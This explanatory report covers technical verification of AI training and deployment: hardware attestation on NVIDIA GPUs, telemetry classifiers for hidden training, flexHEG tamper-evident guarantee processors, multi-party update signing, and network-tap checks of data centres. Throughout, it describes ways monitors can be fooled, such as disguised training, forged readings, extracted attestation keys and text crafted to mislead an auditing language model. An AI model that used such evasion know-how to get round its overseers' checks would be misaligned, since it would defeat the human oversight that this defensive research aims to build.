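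Researchers have a reason to take part because a certificate makes their results more credible. A developer with something to hide has a reason to avoid the monitor, and could train a second model on a machine without it. The certificate, like a passed replay, covers only the declared run.

The certificate does not cover the starting weights either. Liu and Sharma allow any starting weights so that the system can handle fine-tuning, and they assume that a verifier with access to them could spot any large amount of undeclared information. This assumption is risky because weight-based monitors easily miss backdoors. It is safer when training starts from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a known seed.

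How much the verifier can check also depends on what the developer discloses. If the training data and the weights are both open, the certificate can show which data the developer used and which it left out. If only the weights are open, the certificate can still show that particular test questions were not in the training data. It certifies nothing about a model available only through an online service, as most frontier models are, because the verifier has no checkpoint to compare with the record. To check such a model, a regulator would need confidential access to the weights and some assurance that the service was running them.

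## Trusted execution on today's AI chips

The attestor in Training Witnesses must keep its signing keys secret from a developer who runs the machine. Liu and Sharma hide the keys by scrambling the program, but that technique has a poor record. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would hide the keys in hardware instead. Chipmakers call this confidential computing. According to Edgeless Systems, which sells software for it, only Intel and AMD processors offered it before NVIDIA's H100 GPU reached the market in late 2022.

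### How a GPU joins a TEE

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that a GPU can form a complete TEE only together with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read everything inside the virtual machine. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a unique key, so the hypervisor and the machine's administrators cannot read it.

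The GPU needs a safe way to exchange data with that memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes one. The driver, the program that controls the GPU, encrypts the data and places them in a shared area of memory. The GPU fetches them, decrypts them and stores them in a protected region of its own memory. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and the driver and the GPU both count the messages, so nobody can resend an old one unnoticed. If the courier firm's machine worked this way, its administrators could intercept the weights 2.16 and 1.22 on their way to the GPU, but could not read them or change them unnoticed.

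A single confidential virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs of the Hopper (H100) or the newer Blackwell generation. In the eight-GPU mode, Blackwell chips also encrypt the data they exchange with each other, but Hopper chips do not. A training run on 10,000 Blackwell GPUs would need at least 1,250 confidential virtual machines. The verifier would have to check each one and make sure that they exchanged weight updates only with each other.

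### One attestation, from chip to verifier

Suppose the courier's regulator wants to know whether the firm's machine is running the monitor it approved. The evidence starts with a unique private key that NVIDIA burns into each H100 at the factory. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the chip starts, it checks its firmware and runs it only if NVIDIA signed it. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next restart. The GPU also hashes the firmware, producing values called measurements.

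The regulator sends the machine a random number. As a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the process, the driver passes the request to a controller on the GPU, which returns signed measurements. The processor produces a similar report about the virtual machine. The regulator can then make five checks:

| Check | What a pass shows |
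|---|---|
| The report contains the regulator's random number | The report is new |
| NVIDIA issued the chip's certificate and has not revoked it | The key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip |
| The signature matches the certificate | Nobody altered the report on the way |
| The GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values | The GPU has approved firmware and an approved driver |
| The processor's report matches the expected virtual machine | The virtual machine started with the approved monitor |

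The verifier also checks that NVIDIA's answer about revocation is new, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. Otherwise the firm could replay an answer from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate.

The processor's report is essential because the GPU's report does not cover the monitor. Intel runs a service that checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and combines the results. Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete solution.

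The whole procedure depends on signature schemes. Anyone who could calculate a chip's private key from its public key could sign a false report that passed every check. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the public cannot tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect attestation. They say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Moving existing chips to those standards could be difficult, because each chip's identity depends on a key that NVIDIA burned in at the factory.

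### Putting a weight monitor inside

A TEE would considerably strengthen a weight monitor against a developer who attacks only with software. The developer's operating system could no longer change what the monitor reads from memory. The monitor could also sign its log with a key that exists only inside the TEE, so the developer could withhold an entry but not forge one. The developer could still cut the machine's power or network connection, which NVIDIA does not claim to prevent, so the verifier would have to treat unexplained gaps in the log as violations.

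However, chipmakers designed TEEs mainly to protect a tenant from the machine's owner. A hospital that rents a cloud computer, for example, can use a TEE to hide patient records from the cloud company. The hospital chooses all the software in its virtual machine, so it has no reason to protect one program from another. With a weight monitor, the machine's owner is the developer being monitored, who also writes the training code that runs beside the monitor. If that code has administrator rights inside the virtual machine, it can interfere with the monitor much as it could without a TEE. The regulator must therefore restrict the training code's rights or put the monitor in a separate protected environment.

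The attestation also describes mainly how the virtual machine started. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) lists its contents as the processor model, the version of the processor's internal code and the measured state at launch. If the courier firm loads a new training script an hour later, the regulator will learn of it only if the approved software records such changes. The regulator would then have to approve each new version, as in the stricter form of Shavit's scheme, or settle for rules about what any script may do.

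A monitor cannot verify that the data it receives are true, even if it is perfectly protected. If the courier firm listed a hospital delivery under the address of the car park next door, the TEE would train on the false record and produce an accurate, signed log of having done so. It would also have no record of a second model that the firm trained on another GPU with confidential computing switched off. A TEE therefore improves fidelity and reporting but does little for coverage.

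The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which signs the firmware, issues the certificates and supplies the reference values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a verifier that outsiders can run, but that verifier still compares the evidence with values that NVIDIA signed. A company or government that could obtain NVIDIA's signing keys, or order NVIDIA to use them, could make altered firmware look genuine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis, calls the system "a major step forward" but says that NVIDIA's proprietary components still make analysis difficult. A US regulator checking a US company may accept these limitations, but China would find it much harder to accept such evidence about American data centres.

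### Chip counters as a test of what other GPUs are doing

For coverage, a verifier must be able to detect training on chips that are supposedly doing other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary chip counters are enough to do this. Once a second, they read nine values: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates of data sent and received. None of these reveals the weights or the training data, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip.

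They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. The runs included training, inference (using a finished model) and unrelated work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to identify training from 30 seconds of readings.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. That false alarm rate is high for a large data centre. If 10,000 GPUs were all doing permitted work, about 300 would be flagged in any half-minute. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training. It could also investigate only GPUs that stayed flagged for hours, but this would not help much if the classifier mistook the same permitted program for training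 every time.

Training is hard to disguise because it needs more computation than inference on the same amount of text. Inference consists of a forward pass, which calculates the model's output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A developer can hide the extra work among other tasks, but then the training takes longer.

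In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. They estimated how well it would handle unfamiliar disguises by leaving one family of disguises out of training at a time and testing the classifier on that family.

| Disguise, unfamiliar to the classifier | Detection or accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designed without access to the classifier's internals | 95.2% on average |
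| Training spread across several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| Designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier | 43–87% |

Before the classifier was retrained, detection fell as low as 6% against an evader who had studied it. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often. The result for several GPUs is encouraging because frontier training always uses many, but the largest tests used a single machine with eight. We don't yet know whether the signals are as clear in a cluster of thousands.

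### Making the counters trustworthy

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. The first rents GPUs from a cloud provider and controls only its own software. The provider can read the counters itself, so the results apply fairly directly. The second owns or operates the hardware and could report false readings. Against this evader, the 98.2% figure is meaningful only if the readings are genuine, and Rahman and Tajdari require three protections to ensure this.

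The first is a tamper-resistant read path, which takes readings from a part of the chip that the operator cannot alter. Without it, software with enough privileges could show the monitor readings from an idle GPU while the real one was training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that such read paths do not yet exist. Attestation does not fill this gap, because it identifies the firmware but does not certify temperature or power readings.

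The second protection is signed telemetry. The GPU would sign its readings with a key held in hardware and include a fresh challenge from the verifier. This would stop the operator from replacing today's readings with ones recorded last week during permitted work. Current GPUs already sign attestation reports, so engineers would extend an existing function to a continuous stream of readings.

The third is secure boot of the monitoring software, which would stop the operator from installing a classifier that labels everything as inference. This is the closest to being available, since a TEE can already attest to the program it started with. The attestation would have to cover the classifier's weights and the code that prepares the readings, because changing either could change the classification.

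These protections are also in some tension with confidential computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA turns off the GPU's profiling counters in full confidential mode because they might reveal what a tenant is doing. These may not be the nine counters in the study, but a regulator would want some of the same information that a tenant's TEE is meant to hide. The verifier would have to confirm that the readings it needs remain available in that mode.

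### An auditor in a box

A TEE can also help with interpretation, because software inside it can examine material that the developer does not want to show anyone. In 2026, researchers released a prototype "auditor in a box", an open-weight language model that runs inside a TEE and checks confidential data for two parties who distrust each other.

Both parties first sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the code and prompts to run, and the permitted output. Each then encrypts its material so that only the TEE can read it. Attestation shows that the TEE is running the agreed program, and a simple filter limits the output, if necessary to a single yes or no.

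The courier's regulator could use this to look for hospital deliveries. Training Witnesses would let the regulator search the training record only for exact text it already knew. A language model inside the box could read all the delivery notes and recognise "Ward 4, ask for the night nurse" as a hospital delivery. If the model gave one yes-or-no answer a week, at most 52 bits of information would leave the box in a year, so the firm could keep its customer list private.

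The model will sometimes be wrong, so the proposal includes an appeals process. If the courier's note referred to a ward in a prison, the firm could submit evidence of this to the box, which would assess it under rules both sides had signed. A public log would record every appeal, because otherwise a dishonest firm could secretly submit slightly different explanations until the model accepted one.

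Both sides can inspect an open model, but the firm can also practise on its own copy until it finds text that misleads the model. A closed model would be harder to practise on, but both sides would have to trust whoever supplied it. The proposal is to screen for attempts at manipulation and treat confirmed ones as misconduct, which might deter a firm that fears being caught.

The more basic problem is that the firm chooses which records to submit. Under the proposal, a human auditor with access to the firm's systems would return regularly to check that the box is still connected to the real data. The regulator could also require the records to match the hashes in the training transcript, then replay parts of the run to test whether the firm had trained on them. The replay would provide evidence that the box was interpreting the right data.

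### When the owner can open the machine

The auditor in a box and a weight monitor inside a TEE both depend on nobody being able to extract the TEE's secrets. According to SecurityWeek, researchers with physical access to the machines extracted attestation keys from commercial Intel and AMD TEEs in 2025, which also affected NVIDIA's GPU attestation. With such a key, a developer could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one to a remote verifier.

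The chipmakers responded that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel likewise kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). NVIDIA aims to protect against "basic" physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

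A technical paper from Intel (2026) describes two modes of the company's memory protection. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, stores a check code with each small block of memory to detect changes.

| Protection | Against software, both modes | Against physical attacks, standard mode | Against physical attacks, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
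| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back in place | Yes | No | No |

A monitor needs the second and third of these protections at least as much as the first, because a developer already knows its own weights and mainly wants to falsify the record of them. Intel (2025) confirms that the stronger mode can help against some physical attacks, and advises anyone relying on a TEE to understand how well the machine's owner physically protects it. That advice is sensible for a hospital choosing a cloud provider, but a regulator who suspects the owner cannot rely on the owner's physical security.

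There has been some progress since. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a different weakness that also requires physical access. AMD again considered it out of scope, but this time released firmware updates as an extra precaution. Preventing physical access is not always enough, either. Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in 2026 that let a malicious host forge AMD attestation reports using software alone.

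### Proving where a machine is

Because the chipmakers exclude physical attacks, a verifier needs to know who has custody of the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that ordinary attestation does not show this. It proposes combining the TEE's evidence with evidence from a separate security chip tied to the data-centre provider. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a simpler Intel scheme as a draft standard. The owner or cloud provider signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named organisation, and the verifier matches the statement with the identity in the machine's attestation.

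These schemes are useful when the developer rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. The cloud provider can then vouch for the machines' location, and the developer's staff may never have physical access to them. If the developer owns the data centre, it would be vouching for the location of its own machines.

A dishonest provider could also help the developer. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a colluding operator could remove a machine from its data centre and keep producing valid proofs until the ownership statement expired or the provider updated its records. Intel's software gives these statements a default lifetime of five years, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. A regulator would need much more frequent renewals, and inspections to confirm that the machines were still in the data centre.

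*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that firmware or driver updates could add some verification features using existing secure boot and TEEs. That would be much faster than waiting for new chips. But the paper also calls for strong protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including governments, which today's commercial TEEs do not offer. Hardware designed for treaties, such as the flexHEG proposal, would put the monitoring components in a protective enclosure.

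## Purpose-built monitoring hardware: the flexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal for AI chips whose owner may be the adversary, a case that commercial TEEs mostly don't cover. Each chip would sit in a protective enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. This processor would observe the chip's work, check it against an agreed rule and sign a statement of the result.

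The idea comes from the researcher David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned three reports on it, which appeared in 2025. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes hardware that meets strict security requirements without giving anyone a hidden way to spy on its owner. His original version would enforce rules entirely by itself, so no authority would need to know where a chip was or who owned it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible for early devices. For example, a chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody could justify trusting untried hardware without occasional inspections.

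The more modest version relies on signed "receipts". If the courier firm trained its model on such a chip, the first receipt might record that weights of 2.0 and 1.0, plus a batch of data with a certain hash, produced weights of 2.16 and 1.22. Guarantee processors could combine millions of receipts into one short claim, such as "this model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations", without revealing the details. Training Witnesses produces a similar record in software, but here the signing keys would be in hardware that the developer cannot open without detection.

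### What a weight monitor could see

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several places to put the monitor. A monitor closer to the chip's circuits can observe more but takes longer to build.

| Where the monitor runs | What it could observe | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | Programs and data loaded for training | A commercial TEE |
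| Firmware on the AI chip | The chip's memory, including the weights | The chipmaker's closed design and its signature |
| A plug-in device | Power use, and weights copied from memory | The route from the memory to the device |
| An interlock on the data path | Data entering and leaving the chip, and weights copied from memory | The enclosure, and the route from the memory |
| A dedicated block inside the chip | Memory and internal signals | The chipmaker and the factory |

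Firmware is attractive because the hardware it needs already exists. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU, and one of them can access all of the GPU's memory. Firmware on that processor could take the weight snapshots that Shavit proposed. But outsiders would find it hard to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip is doing.

A plug-in device would be easier to audit. NVIDIA already lets other companies' devices read its chips' memory directly, although its confidential computing mode currently blocks this. But the readings pass through several components on the way to the device, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify them.

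The interlock addresses part of this problem. It is a guarantee processor that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. Suppose chip A holds the courier's distance weight, now 2.16. For a delivery of 3 km, the interlock would measure an input of 3 and an output of 6.48, and could calculate the weight from these without relying on anything inside the chip. In a real network, each output depends on far too many weights to calculate them this way. The guarantee processor would instead read some weights from memory, repeat a random part of the calculation and compare its result with the chip's.

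Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip. If it rechecked a random one in 192 operations, it would have a 90% chance of catching a developer who falsified 441 of them. At their rough figure of ten large operations per second, 441 operations take less than a minute of training. The calculation assumes that the processor's memory readings are genuine, which the interlock alone does not guarantee.

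The most practical place for an interlock is the network card, which data-centre operators can replace without redesigning the AI chip. But in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, 72 chips exchange data over separate links, so a monitor on the network card would miss that traffic. Seventy-two Rubin chips could perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> 16-bit operations in a year, so a network-card monitor is much better suited to the largest runs than to small ones.

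### Counting operations across a cluster

Interlocks could also count the computation used to produce a model. Each interlock would log the operations its chip performs and attach the log to any data it sends. The receiving interlock would merge that log with its own.

The log needs a separate entry for every chip to avoid double-counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries give the correct counts of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. For a million chips, the log would take only about 30 megabytes.

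The operation count is too low if a developer brings in the results of earlier training as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that auditors inspect outside data or that the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month wait, a developer who chained ten runs would wait more than two years in total. This would help with coverage, but only on chips that have the hardware.

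### Enclosures that show tampering and enclosures that respond to it

A tamper-evident enclosure shows traces if someone opens it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion and trigger an immediate response, such as erasing the secret keys or permanently disabling the chip.

Verification may need only tamper evidence. Suppose the courier's guarantee processor reports what the firm trains but does not restrict it. If the firm opens the enclosure in March and an inspector finds the damage in June, the regulator can treat this as a violation and discard the chip's reports since the last inspection. A covert adversary wants to appear compliant, so it has good reason to leave the enclosure alone.

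Suppose the chip is meant to refuse any training on hospital deliveries for five years. A damaged seal will not stop a firm that breaks its promise openly, because the firm will have a working chip without the restriction. An enforcement system therefore has to disable the chip before the owner can remove the restriction.

Tamper evidence reveals a breach only when someone inspects the device. Until then, a firm that had opened the enclosure could forge reports if the signing key survived. One remedy is to derive the key from physical properties of the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure destroys the key. Another is to have each device frequently signal that it is intact, and to investigate any device that stops signaling.

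Either kind of enclosure has to allow for cooling and repairs in a working data centre. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to get through the barrier. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians can't open the enclosures, operators will need spare chips inside them. A false alarm in a tamper-responsive enclosure could also destroy a working chip.

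Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they cannot estimate what this would cost per device. That cost matters because hiding a large training run would require opening thousands of enclosures, while copying out a model might require opening only one.

### Cost, schedule and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne guess how much extra cost developers would tolerate, rather than estimating what the hardware would cost. Their figures are 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from the top. Encryption is one of the few overheads they calculate. On an H100, it would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for data sent to the wider network, about 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips, and about 11% for all memory traffic. This favours a monitor at the edge of a server over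 one that protects every memory chip.

The flexHEG reports estimate that developing a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its four main parts (the enclosure, the processor, the activity log and the automated checks) would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of integrating them. If integration goes smoothly, deployment could follow within two to four years through firmware or added components. Building the system into the chips themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time needed for new chips to displace old ones, so a manufacturer that began at the end of 2026 would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. The reports' original goal was deployment at scale by 2027.

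Work so far has mostly produced separate parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented tests of a tamper response that destroys a GPU. A team listed in the directory of PL Network, a technology network, says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware that enforces policies, and has raised philanthropic seed funding. No complete flexHEG is publicly known to have monitored a frontier training run.

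IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal by one of the flexHEG authors for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting. Industry would then develop it further. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests a less demanding route, which would extend existing attestation to a whole data centre and add tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders could access. This could be ready sooner, but it would still have many of the weaknesses of today's chips.

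### Who signs the updates

A guarantee processor needs updates, because its software will have bugs and training methods will change. Whoever controls the updates also controls the monitor. A malicious update could make the monitor ignore a forbidden run, reveal the developer's secrets or shut down the chip.

The proposed safeguard accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. If five states each hold one key and four signatures are enough, no state can change the monitor alone, but four can outvote the fifth. If all five must sign, each has a veto. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major powers to insist on a veto, because other states could otherwise agree on rules aimed at them. But a veto also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be.

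For a monitor that only reports, updates can be voluntary. Each signed report includes the version of the software that produced it, and the verifier can reject reports from old versions. Enforcement is harder because an owner could decline to install a stricter rule. Aarne and Petrie would therefore make each version expire, perhaps after three months, and lock the chip if the owner has not installed a new one.

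Expiry dates give the signatories new leverage. As the deadline for the chips approached, a state with a veto could refuse to sign anything until the others made concessions. To prevent this, a majority could be allowed to extend the old version. But if too few signatures are needed, a small group could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.

Enforcement could also fail badly if one state secretly found a way around the rules. That state could then veto any change and leave its rivals restricted. Under a system that only verifies, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the violation. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable. This is a good argument for building a weight monitor without the power to stop training.

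### Trusting a monitor that a rival made

Suppose China has to run American guarantee processors in its data centres, or the United States has to run Chinese ones. The country running the processors may fear that they leak secrets or contain a kill switch. The other country may fear that the first has helped design in a weakness to use later.

Aarne and Petrie's main answer is an open design that experts from every side can examine, with a written reason for each choice. They recommend designing the enclosure jointly from scratch, because mathematical proof works less well for physical security than for software. If the two sides cannot cooperate, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would release a result only if both processors agreed. They suggest this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. Using two processors would protect each side from a dishonest report,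 but if a disagreement locks the chip, either side's processor could be used for sabotage.

To check that factories follow the design, Aarne and Petrie propose on-site inspectors and cameras, independent testing, and detailed imaging of finished devices chosen at random. If inspectors examine one device in a thousand and *n* devices are altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. The table applies this formula to the Rubin chips from the earlier examples, running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

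| Altered devices | What they might be enough for | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying a model out of the system | 0.1% |
| 79 | A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year | 8% |
| 3,964 | A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year | 98% |

The sample is therefore a strong defence against a very large hidden run, a weak defence against a smaller one, and almost no defence against model theft.

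Distributing devices at random makes the sample more likely to include an altered one. If a buyer receives a random 5% of the factory's output, the factory would have to alter about 1,580 devices for 79 to reach that buyer, and that chance rises to 79%. Random distribution helps much less if the buyer takes half the output, as a large state might.

Inspectors also have to recognise the alteration. If imaging reveals it only half the time, the chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 altered devices falls from 63% to 39%. If the factory alters every device in the same way, the sample is certain to include an altered device, so detection depends on whether imaging reveals the alteration. Petrie and Aarne suggest using chips whose logic is configured after manufacture. The regular structure of these chips may make them easier to inspect, and a factory that does not know the final configuration would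 find it harder to plant a useful flaw.

Aarne and Petrie think these layers together would make tampering at the factory extremely difficult. They are judging their own design, which nobody has built, and they recommend paying outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with a design that doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

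### The H20 dispute

Distrust of a chip's maker is already affecting trade. The H20 is an AI chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export limits. On July 31, 2025, a few weeks after the US government agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature.

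The regulator published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would help hackers. Outsiders could not easily check either side's claims, because the chip's design is proprietary.

An open design and random imaging would have let the two sides test the accusation. They might not have ended the dispute, since China also had commercial and political reasons to favour its own chips. A flexHEG would also openly include a component that can read the chip's data and, in the enforcement version, stop the chip from working, which is much of what the regulator said it feared. China would probably find it much easier to accept a monitor that can only report, and whose owner decides when to send the report.

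### US chip-security bills

The tracking proposals that worried China are now close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would require a way to track chips' locations through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips.

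In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

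Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the House version contained all three by December 8, including the Chip Security Act, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum to bipartisan criticism of NVIDIA's chief executive and doubts about the company's compliance with export rules.

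The Chip Security Act covers only the location of chips, so it would not create a monitor for the weights they train. Reliable location checks would help a verifier find missing chips, which is part of the coverage problem. But if the United States imposed tracking unilaterally, China would also have more reason to distrust American chips, including any that carried a monitor under a future treaty.

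## Checking a data centre from its network traffic

A flexHEG places a monitor beside every chip, so rival states have to agree on a processor that both trust. Some researchers would rather monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world than the chips inside it.

Baker and colleagues split the verifier's task into checking the work that the developer declares and ruling out work that it does not declare. The verifier can do the first by replay, but not the second. To rule out undeclared work, it needs evidence about everything the machines did, from a source that the developer cannot edit. The network cables are a promising source because the results of useful work normally leave through them.

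Undeclared work could also happen at a hidden site, where nobody monitors the cables. Besides satellite images, Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' documents and inspecting data centres for concealed rooms during construction.

### Why avoid a shared chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that both sides are dishonest. It treats the developer as a government colluding with all its companies to break the agreement, and the verifier as another such group that wants to use the monitoring equipment to steal the developer's weights.

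Cankaya argues that researchers should mostly stop trying to build a processor that both parties could trust. A factory can sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

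In his design, each side trusts only its own computers. Simple optical parts, which both sides can inspect, control what each computer receives and sends. The equipment should be available off the shelf and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer queries the courier firm's model about a delivery of 3 km with 4 stops. The declared weights are 2.203 and 1.281, so the model outputs 11.73 minutes.

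A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, hashes all the traffic, including the question and the answer, and sends only the hashes to the regulator. The tap runs no software and cannot distinguish a delivery estimate from any other data. A glass splitter gives the firm a copy of the tap's output, and the firm recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets. The firm stores the original traffic and keeps a manifest of which hashes belong to which request.

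Weeks later, the regulator happens to pick this hash to check. Its challenge travels over a one-way link to a secure evaluation environment, which is a small, isolated group of computers inside the firm's data centre. The firm, the regulator and a third party have each supplied one system. The firm gives all three the original traffic, the weights and the settings. Each system confirms that the traffic matches the hash, repeats the calculation and checks the request against the agreed rules. If all three agree, the regulator learns only that the hash passed.

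If the firm had secretly used the weights it trained on hospital deliveries (2.443 and 1.341), the recorded answer would have been 12.69 minutes. The declared weights cannot produce that number, so the check would fail. This check tests whether the model in use is the one in the training record, which replaying the training run does not test.

For a large model, the evaluation environment needs AI chips, which are too complex for either side to secure fully. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer therefore sends the inputs, but not the developer's answer, to an ordinary AI chip, so a compromised chip cannot simply copy that answer.

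If the firm cannot produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails the challenge. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because it can come from a hardware error, a software bug or a hidden model. The system deters nobody if the verifier accepts every excuse, but treating every mismatch as cheating will soon make the agreement collapse. In a forum post, Naci Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical error rates in advance and agree on how to investigate mismatches, but he does not specify the procedure. One reader of the post objected that the false alarm rate limits what any such procedure can establish, whoever runs it.

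Cankaya's alternative to the evaluation environment is zero-knowledge proofs. He calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If all of those requests passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The data centre in his example handles 17 billion requests a day, so almost 5 million forbidden ones could still go unnoticed each day.

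### What each side still has to trust

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Glass splitters and one-way links | Both | Either side can take samples to a laboratory |
| Network tap | Verifier | The developer sees and recomputes everything it sends |
| Gateway that re-sends the hashes, to remove hidden signals | Developer | The verifier compares what went in with what came out |
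| Each party's evaluation computer | The party that supplied it | No result leaves unless the computers agree |
| Walls, guards, cameras and cabling | Both | Mixed teams of guards and surprise inspections |

The last row is the most demanding. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that network taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to work. Otherwise, a developer might get data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks verifiers can realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The evaluation environment needs much stricter protection, because there the verifier's own computers handle the developer's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. It might fill only three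 server racks, which would make it easier to guard.

Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers' requests without much outside communication, so a tap at its edge captures mostly requests and responses. A large training run spreads over many such groups, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the much faster internal links, probably recording only random samples. Engineers are still testing whether simple glass splitters work at those speeds.

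### A gateway for all traffic

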